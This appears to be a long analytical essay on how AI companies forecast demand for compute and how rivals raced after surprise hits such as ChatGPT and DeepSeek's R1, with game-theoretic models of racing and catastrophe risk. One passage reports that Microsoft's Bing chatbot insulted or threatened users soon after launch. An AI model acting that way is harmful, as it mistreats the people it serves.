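Even that weaker policy would cause frequent shortages. In Amodei's round-number example, $100 billion of compute can support $150 billion of revenue, so the company breaks even when demand is two-thirds of what it can serve. To break even at the tenth percentile of demand, it can therefore build 1.5 times the capacity needed to serve that demand. Under the forecast above, this is about 3.7 units against a median demand of 10, and the company would run short 82% of the time. It could build more if it had enough savings to survive a bad year.

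### What Anthropic has promised to pay

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus (S-1) of October 2026 disclosed commitments of at least $475 billion for future cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including leases. Anthropic owes much of this even if its customers use little computing. An amended prospectus in November put its purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, EconoTimes reports. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, equal to about 87% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October.

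Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn point out. If demand fell, Anthropic could lose revenue within weeks and still owe years of payments for data centres. The company has been trying to reduce this risk by offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multi-year contracts.

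These commitments are enormous but cautious compared with Anthropic's past growth. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). At that rate, $106 billion of compute a year would support about $220 billion of revenue, less than three times October's run-rate. Anthropic had grown by a larger multiple in the first nine months of 2026. It can still sign more contracts, and Mowshowitz expects that it will need to.

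Anthropic also looks further from bankruptcy than Amodei's example suggests. Mowshowitz notes that it had $131 billion on hand, almost twice what it owes over the next year. Amodei was explaining why he would not buy a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year, and the risk of bankruptcy is much smaller at the level he chose.

### Why caution may not fully explain the shortages

An AI developer can use spare chips for research, whereas an unsold newspaper is worthless the next day. Amodei told Patel that a company that overestimates demand loses money but has "all the compute for research in the world". If research recovers half the cost of unused capacity in the original example, the surplus cost falls from 6 to 3, the best plan rises from 7.6 units to 12.2, and the chance of a shortage falls below half. A developer that values research highly enough should therefore plan for more than the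 median demand.

Amodei thinks the value of extra research compute falls once a company has a lot of it, so research would recover only part of the cost. He rejected Patel's suggestion that Anthropic was systematically underinvesting in compute, saying demand was hard to predict.

Shortages can also turn out to be expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic bought it because it had reserved too little, the shortage cost it what it paid above the price of reserved capacity, plus the business it lost while customers waited. A company that discovers this should plan for a higher percentile of forecast demand next time.

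The newsvendor rule also implies that rich companies should run short less often, because a surplus can't bankrupt them. In 2026 Amazon planned to invest $200 billion, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). The best-known shortages have been at OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, which have no older business of that size to fall back on. That fits the prediction, but Google's shortages may also be harder to see, because it can move machines between its products without telling anyone.

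Caution about building too much capacity cannot explain why OpenAI's staff guessed so low about ChatGPT. They were betting on the number of users, and a wrong bet would not have left anyone with unused capacity. OpenAI also set up more capacity than most of them thought it would need.

Companies might instead be cautious about what they tell investors. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz says that revenue projections for OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly been too low. He suspects that the companies deliberately lowball their projections, both to beat them and because most people would not believe the real numbers. This would explain why Anthropic told investors to expect two- to threefold growth in 2026 while trying to plan for tenfold. But Mowshowitz only suspects this motive, and outsiders with no investors to impress also underestimated AI revenue in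 2025.

### Demand that full servers don't record

In early 2023 ChatGPT's servers were still turning users away, according to Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023). People who gave up would not have been counted as active users. A developer that bases its next forecast on the number of active users will start from too low a figure.

A developer that mistakes the number of users it served for demand can keep underestimating demand even if the rest of its forecast is right. Suppose 1.5 million people a day want to use a product but its servers can handle only a million, so the records show a million users. The developer correctly predicts that demand will grow by half over the next year and prepares for 1.5 million. But demand grows from 1.5 million to 2.25 million, and the developer again falls short by a third. The same thing happens the following year. Of all the proposed causes,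 this is the clearest reason a company would underestimate demand repeatedly.

This explanation works only if the developer ignores the people it turned away, which seems unlikely at a company that has just had to pause sign-ups. OpenAI could count the visitors who saw a message that ChatGPT was at capacity, and it could keep a waiting list. But counting visitors can overstate demand, because someone who tries ten times in an afternoon looks like ten people. A developer that treated every refused request as a lost customer would build far too much capacity.

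Usage limits hide demand more effectively. A subscriber who knows that a large task would use up the week's allowance may never ask the model to do it, so there is no refused request to count. OpenAI's records will therefore not show how much people would use Astra without the limits of the revised $200 plan.

Some of the people a developer turns away go to a competitor, which Amodei has named as a downside of running short, according to EconoTimes. This raises the competitor's demand, and if the competitor mistakes those people for permanent customers, it will overestimate future demand and plan for too much.

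## What did rivals do after a surprise hit?

Google opened a chatbot to the public less than four months after ChatGPT came out, and sped up its safety reviews in the meantime. OpenAI released a new model within weeks of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and another within weeks of Google's Gemini 3 that November, but it had already been working on both, so these releases are harder to attribute to a rival's success.

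A large model takes months to build, so a release that follows a rival's hit by a few days or weeks was mostly finished beforehand:

| Rival's hit | Response | Days later | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Microsoft's new Bing, 7 February 2023 | 69 | OpenAI's next model, which Microsoft had seen that summer |
| ChatGPT | Anthropic's Claude, 14 March 2023 | 104 | A first version of Claude, from spring 2022 |
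| ChatGPT | Google's Bard, 21 March 2023 | 111 | A chatbot that Google had chosen not to open to everyone |
| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, 29 January | 9 | Almost certainly the trained model |
| DeepSeek's R1 | OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January | 11 | The finished model and an approximate release date |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 11 December | 23 | A model in development |

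### Google's caution before ChatGPT

In 2021, Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, and warned that people could misuse it and that it could spread false or biased information. Google later let a group of novelists try a writing assistant based on LaMDA, but did not offer the public an open-ended chatbot.

Four weeks before ChatGPT's release, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that Google did not want to let people mass-produce text without controls, at least "not at this stage", and that it would not be responsible for Google to lead the way (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). The interview is unusually good evidence of what Google would have done without ChatGPT, because Ghahramani described Google's policy before anyone knew that ChatGPT would be popular.

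Google did not change its public position straight away. On 5 December, five days after ChatGPT's launch, James Manyika, another senior executive, was still stressing that the company had to be thoughtful about AI's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). At a staff meeting that month, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had already built LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had the technology but needed to protect its reputation for accuracy, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* also reports that executives told employees a hasty release could damage the brand.

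If Pichai and Dean were right that Google already had the technology, they mainly learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot. That makes Google the best available test of whether surprise demand, rather than a surprising technical advance, makes a rival speed up. Their answer also suggests that Google's restraint was partly commercial. A company has less reason to hold back a product for fear of embarrassment once millions of people are happily using a competitor's product that makes the same mistakes.

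### The "code red" and the faster reviews

About three weeks after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, upended the work of several groups, and the company moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help build and release AI products before a conference in May, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Pichai also asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help review its AI strategy, more than three years after they gave up their executive roles (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*).

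Moving trust and safety staff onto new products may not have directly cut safety work. The reports do not give the number of people who moved or their new duties, and some may have continued to check products for harm. According to ITPro, executives also discussed precautions, including limiting prototypes to 500,000 users and warning those users that the technology could produce false or offensive statements.

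In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation that is stronger evidence of a change in safety standards. It set out three changes:

- a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that products are fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly
- ways for the teams developing AI to carry out their own reviews
- a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk that Google would accept when releasing the technology

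The Green Lane alone might not have weakened the reviews, since a company can approve products faster by cutting delays or adding reviewers. The other two changes are harder to defend, because a team that reviews its own product has a reason to find it safe, and a company that accepts more risk will release some products it would previously have held back. Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase" and called the news disappointing. He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful. As a competitor, he had an interest in making Google look careless, but his reading is hard to dispute, because Google would not have needed to lower its tolerance for risk to catch up.

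Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and let employees try it that month. Many warned that it was not ready. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that one employee asked Bard how to land a plane and how to scuba dive, and concluded that its advice could get people hurt. In March a risk evaluation also found that Bard was not ready. 9to5Google reports that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, overruled the evaluation, though she said the decision was not hers alone. Google opened Bard to users in the US and Britain on 21 March.

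Bloomberg also reported that staff working on AI ethics felt "disempowered and demoralized", and that Google had told them not to get in the way of its new AI products. A spokesperson replied that Google was still investing in those teams. Employees who lose an argument about a launch may be more willing than others to talk to journalists, so the account of their mood may be one-sided. The claim that an evaluation was overruled is more specific, and in reply Gennai disputed only who had made the decision.

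Google is therefore the only case with evidence for three of the four links between surprise demand and reduced safety work. OpenAI's staff underestimated demand for ChatGPT. Google's leaders then reversed a policy they had defended weeks earlier and released a product sooner. The fourth link, reduced safety work, is less certain, but the changes to the reviews and the overruled evaluation both suggest it. However, the harms at issue were mostly false and offensive answers. Bard was no better than ChatGPT, so releasing it a few months early added little to the dangers the public already faced.

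Not everyone thought Google needed to hurry. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told the Associated Press that ChatGPT was too inaccurate and too expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business (O'Brien).

### Microsoft and the new companies

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's speed surprised Google, according to Mollman (2023), and Tech.co names both ChatGPT and the new Bing among the reasons Google released Bard.

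But Microsoft had started before ChatGPT's success. Jordi Ribas, who led engineering on Bing, wrote after the launch that OpenAI had shared its next model (GPT-4) with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT's popularity may have made Microsoft bolder about the launch, but Google would probably have faced a rival search engine with a chatbot in early 2023 anyway.

Microsoft also wanted Google to respond. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Within days of the new Bing's release, users had posted long conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. More testing might have caught the problem, but it isn't clear that ChatGPT was why Microsoft didn't do more.

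New competitors also appeared. Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek all began between March and July 2023. The last two later had surprise hits themselves. Investors also put in more money. Inflection, a chatbot company founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. That was about 60% of the venture capital that the data company PitchBook counted for all of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) in 2022.

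Some of this growth would have happened without ChatGPT. According to ITPro, PitchBook's investment total for 2022 was $2.1 billion, up 425% from 2020, and ChatGPT could not have had much effect on that increase. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 advanced chips by 2021. ChatGPT may have determined when these companies were founded and how much money they could raise, but at least some of the founders were already interested in the field.

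### The response to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek's app became a hit about a week later. R1 was also close in quality to OpenAI's best reasoning model and much cheaper to use, so it is hard to tell whether competitors were responding to the app's popularity, the price or the model's quality.

Altman seemed to admit that OpenAI would speed up. On 28 January he praised R1, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", and added, "we will pull up some releases" (BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*). Three days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model of its own.

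The dates show that o3-mini was not a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI said in December that the model could be out by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked those researchers, wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version and promised to release it in about two weeks, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. The model arrived exactly two weeks later. R1 therefore cannot have shortened the outside testing. Altman did not say which releases he meant to bring forward, so there is no way to check whether any other model came out early.

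DeepSeek's success seemed to change Altman's mind about openness. Pastor reported that Altman, answering questions on Reddit on the day o3-mini launched, acknowledged that OpenAI's lead had shrunk and that the company might have been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed. But he also said that a new approach was not its highest priority. OpenAI released open models in August. If this was a response to DeepSeek, it took more than six months, partly because OpenAI postponed the release in July to run more safety tests.

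In China, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba had probably finished most of the work before R1 came out and at most chose an earlier launch date, because it cannot have trained a large model in nine days and it compared its results with those of DeepSeek's previous model, V3, rather than R1. The launch fell on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of the country was on holiday, and Reuters took the odd date as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek had put on its domestic competitors.

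Other Chinese companies changed their products and plans rather than releasing a model sooner. Tencent began adding R1 to the search function of its messaging app, Weixin. Baidu announced in February that its chatbot would be free from April and that the company would publish its next models openly, although its chief executive had long argued for closed ones. Because DeepSeek had made R1 free to download, competitors could offer it to their own customers instead of racing to match it, an option Google did not have with ChatGPT.

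### OpenAI's own "code red"

Three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, OpenAI declared a "code red" over Google, which had released Gemini 3 two weeks before. Altman told employees in a memo on 1 December 2025 that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that the company would put more resources into improving it, according to Fortune (2025).

Gemini's popularity was only part of the reason. The marketing news site PPC Land noted that the new model had beaten OpenAI's on standard tests. *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* (Muppidi, 2025) cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Gemini's share of chatbot app downloads also rose in late November. But as its title indicates, ChatGPT was still by far the larger product. There is no public sign that Gemini exceeded Google's forecast, so this is a case of a rival's success rather than of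 surprise demand.

Altman may respond to any promising rival, whether or not anyone predicted its success. Someone briefed on his thinking told Fortune (2025) that he sees a new competitor as something like a pandemic, which a company has to fight before it spreads. "You just don’t let any competitor get oxygen," he has said.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and a new image generator on 16 December, and it cannot have built either in that time. The day after the memo, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) cited press reports that a new flagship reasoning model was in development. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters at the GPT-5.2 launch that the extra resources had helped but were not why it came out that week. Her denial is weak evidence, because companies rarely admit to rushing a product. But even if it was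 untrue, the memo could have brought the release forward by a few weeks at most.

The memo had a clearer effect on which products OpenAI delayed. OpenAI postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to PPC Land. So at least some of the resources came from delaying other products, including one meant to bring in revenue. The published accounts do not mention safety teams, so it is unclear whether they also lost staff or computing power. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described a code red as an ordinary way for a business to focus, but also said it was meant to speed up improvement in the models (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI expected the code red to last eight weeks.

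In 2026 OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, and abandoned a billion-dollar deal with Disney. According to the podcast *The AI industry's existential race for profits*, Sora cost too much to run and OpenAI needed the computing power for Codex. Codex competed with Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software, which by then was a great commercial success. The podcast's hosts say that people were using coding agents far more heavily than either company had anticipated. Anthropic rationed use too, by no longer letting customers run OpenClaw, an outside program for running AI agents, on an ordinary subscription and making them pay for what they used.

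It is difficult to tell how much of this was a response to Anthropic. OpenAI would have needed more machines for Codex even if Claude Code had not existed, because its customers were using Codex heavily.

### Rivalry before the surprise

The race may have begun before ChatGPT's success alarmed Google. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did partly because its leaders had heard rumours that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded the year before, was working on a chatbot. If the report is right, fear of a rival helped to cause the surprise hit.

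Anthropic confirmed the rumours in March 2023, when it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, treats the delay as a costly signal. The paper comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security. A costly signal is a statement or action that becomes expensive for the sender if it does not follow through, which gives others a reason to believe it. The paper describes four kinds:

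| Kind of signal | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break | A promise to test models before release |
| Sunk costs | The sender pays from the start | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | The sender commits to paying over time | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | The sender pays at first but can recover the money later | Research into models that are easier to interpret |

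Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classify Claude's delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic kept losing possible revenue while it waited. They argue that by holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to their paper's criticism of OpenAI.

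The strength of the signal depends on how much demand Anthropic expected for a chatbot when it delayed Claude. Even OpenAI's staff expected only modest demand for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's had little reason to expect much more for Claude. If they didn't expect more, Anthropic seemed to be giving up much less in the summer of 2022 than it actually was. Anthropic may still have been sincere, but giving up what looks like a small market is weaker evidence of restraint than knowingly giving up one of the most popular products in the world.

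Keeping Claude private also did not stop it from alarming a competitor, since OpenAI could have hurried because of Claude only if it knew or suspected that Claude existed. A secret product may even be more alarming than a public one, because rivals have to guess how good it is. But a launch in the summer of 2022 might have set off the same rush several months earlier, so Anthropic's delay could have slowed the race without preventing it.

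Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives because of its later conduct. When the company amended one of its core safety principles as competition increased, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. The amendment does not show that the 2022 delay was insincere, because a company can hold back when it has little to lose and find it harder to do so once it has large revenues and several strong competitors.

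### Would it have happened without ChatGPT?

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, argued in early 2023 that ChatGPT had mostly brought forward attention that AI was going to get anyway. He thought language models had become much better than the public realised, and that people would have found out by the time GPT-4 came out. On this view, one should estimate how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how many months, rather than credit it with all the investment that followed.

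Christiano had a stake in the argument because he had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI had used RLHF to make ChatGPT. The argument began as a dispute about whether research on RLHF had done more harm than good.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, thought ChatGPT had made a much larger difference. He estimated that it had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka explained his reasoning. He guessed that total investment in AI, defined broadly, was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, that it varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended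 on how well products did. By his figures, product performance accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that. He considered this a modest share for the most successful AI product ever released.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much the release had sped up AGI. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka thought the new money was more likely than most AI investment to go directly towards AGI, and he thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically.

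Both sets of numbers are guesses, and no later event can confirm either. But the release dates give some idea of how much earlier the rush could have started because of ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public and on Google, ChatGPT started the rush about 15 weeks early. If the new Bing would have been enough, ChatGPT started it about ten weeks early. The effect on AGI's arrival should be smaller than either, because companies need time to hire people and obtain chips before they can turn extra enthusiasm into extra research.

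This reasoning favours Christiano, but it assumes that another product would have caught on in the same way. GPT-4 might have reached the public in a less appealing form if ChatGPT had not shown OpenAI how much people liked a simple chat window. Similar models had been available to programmers for almost a year and had attracted little attention. Microsoft might have launched its chatbot more quietly, and the chatbot might have discouraged imitators because some users found it threatening. If chance matters as much to a product's success as the Music Lab experiment suggests, nobody can be confident that the next chatbot would have been a hit.

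Habryka also expected regulation to become much harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to the race, and he considered both companies less careful than the laboratories that had been leading the field. An estimate in weeks leaves out both worries. A company that commits to AI early also does not return to its old plans on the date it would otherwise have started. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. It might have done so later anyway, but if not, ChatGPT's unexpected success affected Google for much longer than ten or fifteen weeks.

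## Why would news of high demand make rivals speed up?

A surprise hit gives rivals a reason to speed up if it convinces them that the prize for leading is larger than they thought. The prize is how much more the leader gains than the other developers, so it can stay the same even when the whole market turns out to be much bigger. Several mathematical models show when a larger prize should increase both speed and danger, and one experiment has tested how people behave in a simple race.

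### The simplest contest

Economists call a competition in which rivals spend resources to win a prize a contest, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the large literature on them. In the simplest version, n developers each choose how much effort to spend on winning a prize worth V. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If it spends x and the others spend y between them, its expected profit is

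Vx ÷ (x + y) − x.

One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises expected winnings by Vy ÷ (x + y)². The developer therefore adds effort until that gain has fallen to 1. If all n developers are alike, y is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)x ÷ (nx)² = 1. Solving for x gives each developer's effort:

x = V(n − 1) ÷ n².

With three developers and a prize of 9, each spends 2. If the prize triples to 27, each spends 6. A larger prize also attracts newcomers:

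| Developers | Prize | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| 5 | 27 | 4.32 | 21.6 | 1.08 |

If it costs 1 to enter the contest, a prize of 9 supports three developers and a prize of 27 supports five, since a sixth would expect to earn only 0.75. The two newcomers raise total effort from 18 to 21.6, even though each of the original three does less than before they entered. Their entry also removes almost all the extra profit, so the original developers work more than twice as hard as they did before the surprise for about the same reward.

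Nobody knows the size of the prize in advance, so developers have to act on estimates. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the prize is 45 and a 90% chance that it is 5, which averages 9. If a competitor's hit raises the rival's estimate of the chance of the large prize to 55%, the average becomes 27 and the rival triples its effort.

Developers may also interpret the same hit differently. Suppose only one of the three raises its estimate of the prize from 9 to 27, while the other two know this but keep theirs at 9. The first then increases its effort from 2 to about 5.5, and the others cut theirs from 2 to about 1.1 because they have little chance against a rival trying that hard. Total effort rises only from 6 to 7.7, compared with 18 if all three raise their estimates.

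### Why a bigger market need not mean a bigger prize

Suppose the leading developer earns 10 and each of the others earns 1, so the prize for leading is 9. Surprise demand that adds 18 to the leader's earnings alone raises the prize to 27 and triples everyone's effort. If it instead adds 18 to every developer's earnings, the leader earns 28 and the others 19, so the prize is still 9 and nobody has a reason to try harder.

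Surprise demand might instead triple everyone's earnings, to 30 for the leader and 3 for the others. The prize is then 27, and effort triples again. But this result assumes that effort costs money and that this cost doesn't rise as the market grows. If developers hold back because they fear a disaster that would destroy their business, a larger market also gives them more to lose.

The simple contest doesn't include disasters, and its "effort" could be either advertising or faster research. To find out whether a larger prize leads developers to accept more danger, we need a model in which working faster makes a disaster more likely.

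### Gan's model of when a developer accepts delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. A larger share gets the developer to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys every developer's business.

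Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if one has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%.

The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's baseline value |
|---|---|---|
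| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, the fraction of value lost when earnings come a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | How much a head start matters: each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 |
| Π | Commercial prize, which only the winner gets | 3B |
| B | A developer's own stake, which it keeps whether or not it wins, unless there is a catastrophe | Any amount |
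| π | The prize as a share of the developers' combined value, Π ÷ (Π + NB) | 0.5 |

A developer that delays by a month loses a fraction r of its expected value because everything comes later. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, by κ(N − 1) ÷ N² if it starts level with its rivals. Multiplying that drop by Π and dividing by the developer's expected value, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π ÷ N.

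The benefit of delay is a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. Let h be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every developer delayed by a month. Each developer causes only one Nth of the hazard, so a single developer's delay lowers it by h/N, which raises that developer's expected value by the same proportion. It accepts the delay if h/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π ÷ N. Multiplying by N gives Gan's hurdle:

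h ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With the baseline values, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month (a fall of 0.083 in cumulative hazard). The contest for the prize accounts for about 7.5 percentage points of that. A fall of 0.083 would reduce a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73% if all three developers delayed, but only to a little over 74% if one did.

A single rule for all three developers would have a much lower hurdle, 0.25%. When everyone slows down, nobody loses ground to a rival, so the discount rate is the only argument against delay. In Gan's baseline, competing developers put half their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that maximises their joint profits, they finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance.

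### Whether demand enriches the leader or everyone

Surprise demand can raise the hurdle, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on who gains:

| Effect of the surprise | π | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8.3% |
| The prize Π doubles | 0.67 | 10.8% |
| Every developer's own stake B doubles | 0.33 | 5.8% |
| Both double | 0.50 | 8.3% |

If the prize (Π) alone doubled, developers would devote 95% of their compute to research, the most the model allows. Gan finds that they already reach this limit at a hurdle of 10.6%. The period would shrink from 18 months to 14.6, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 81%. If the same surprise also doubled what developers stand to lose (B), it would have no effect, because the possible gain and loss would grow in proportion.

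A rival's hit can also make losing worse. If Google's managers thought ChatGPT threatened its search business, they would have lowered their estimate of what Google would keep if it came second. In Gan's formula, halving B raises the hurdle to 10.8%, just as doubling Π does. An established company might therefore speed up after a rival's hit even if it saw no new money to make.

It is hard to tell which of these cases applies in practice. ChatGPT's success in 2022 did not shut others out, since Anthropic's run-rate revenue was higher than OpenAI's by August 2026. That suggests B is fairly large. But rivals in early 2023 couldn't have known this, and their beliefs at the time determined how fast they went. Rivals may also expect the prize for reaching much more powerful AI first to be harder to share than today's revenue.

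The value of κ, which determines how much a head start counts, matters as much as the size of the prize. At the baseline value, a developer a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are tied. If a head start counted for half as much, developers would put only 8% of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. Surprise demand should therefore cause less racing when customers readily switch to the best model than when they stay with the first product they try.

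Publishing research would also weaken the race in Gan's model. If every developer released its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace of the joint rule. In practice, developers usually publish only after a delay and keep some of their research private, although DeepSeek let competitors download R1.

### Other models of profit and disaster

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the size of the market. In its model, two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop, and continuing risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm weighs that risk against the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits. Multiplying both firms' profits by ten leaves that percentage unchanged, so the firms stop at the same point as before.

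Rivals can even stop racing earlier when customers are willing to pay more. In one version of the model, the firms sell the same product and better technology lowers their costs. Having more customers of the same kind doesn't change when they stop. But if customers will pay more, the firms already earn good margins, so a further cut in costs raises their profits by a smaller percentage. That makes it less worthwhile to risk a disaster that would wipe out those profits. With one set of the paper's values, raising the highest price any customer would pay from 5 to 7 shortens the longest possible race from 0.59 to 0.25 units of time, and at 9 the firms don't race at all.

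Firms do have more reason to race if surprise demand shows that profits rise steeply with capability. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- α, the rate at which a firm's profits grow as its own technology improves
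- β, the rate at which they shrink as its rival's technology improves
- g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed
- λ, the disaster risk while technology is ahead of safety research, which is constant in the simplest version

If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can, and always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. Between the two values, both racing and a safe pace are possible.

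If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and a risk of 0.9 lies between them. If the firms learn from a surprise hit that better technology is worth more than they thought, and α rises to 3, the cutoffs become 1 and 1.5. The risk of 0.9 is now below both, so the firms can no longer sustain a safe pace.

Between the cutoffs, each firm races if it expects the other to race and otherwise holds back. News of a hit could therefore start a race by changing what the firms expect of each other, even if their view of the prize stayed the same. Under either outcome, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, so the model implies that a company that had just fallen behind, as Google seemed to have done after ChatGPT, would speed up.

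### What new competitors do

Each developer does more when newcomers arrive in Gan's baseline, whereas each does less in the simple contest. The hurdle in Gan's baseline rises from 5.0% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each developer takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

That result depends on assuming that extra developers don't add to the total hazard if everyone's research share stays the same. If each new developer brings its own danger, the existing ones may do less research as the field grows. Total risk still rises with each added developer in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

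*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, so it bears more directly on whether racing reduces safety work. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner but with a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though it expects AGI to hurt it more than help it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

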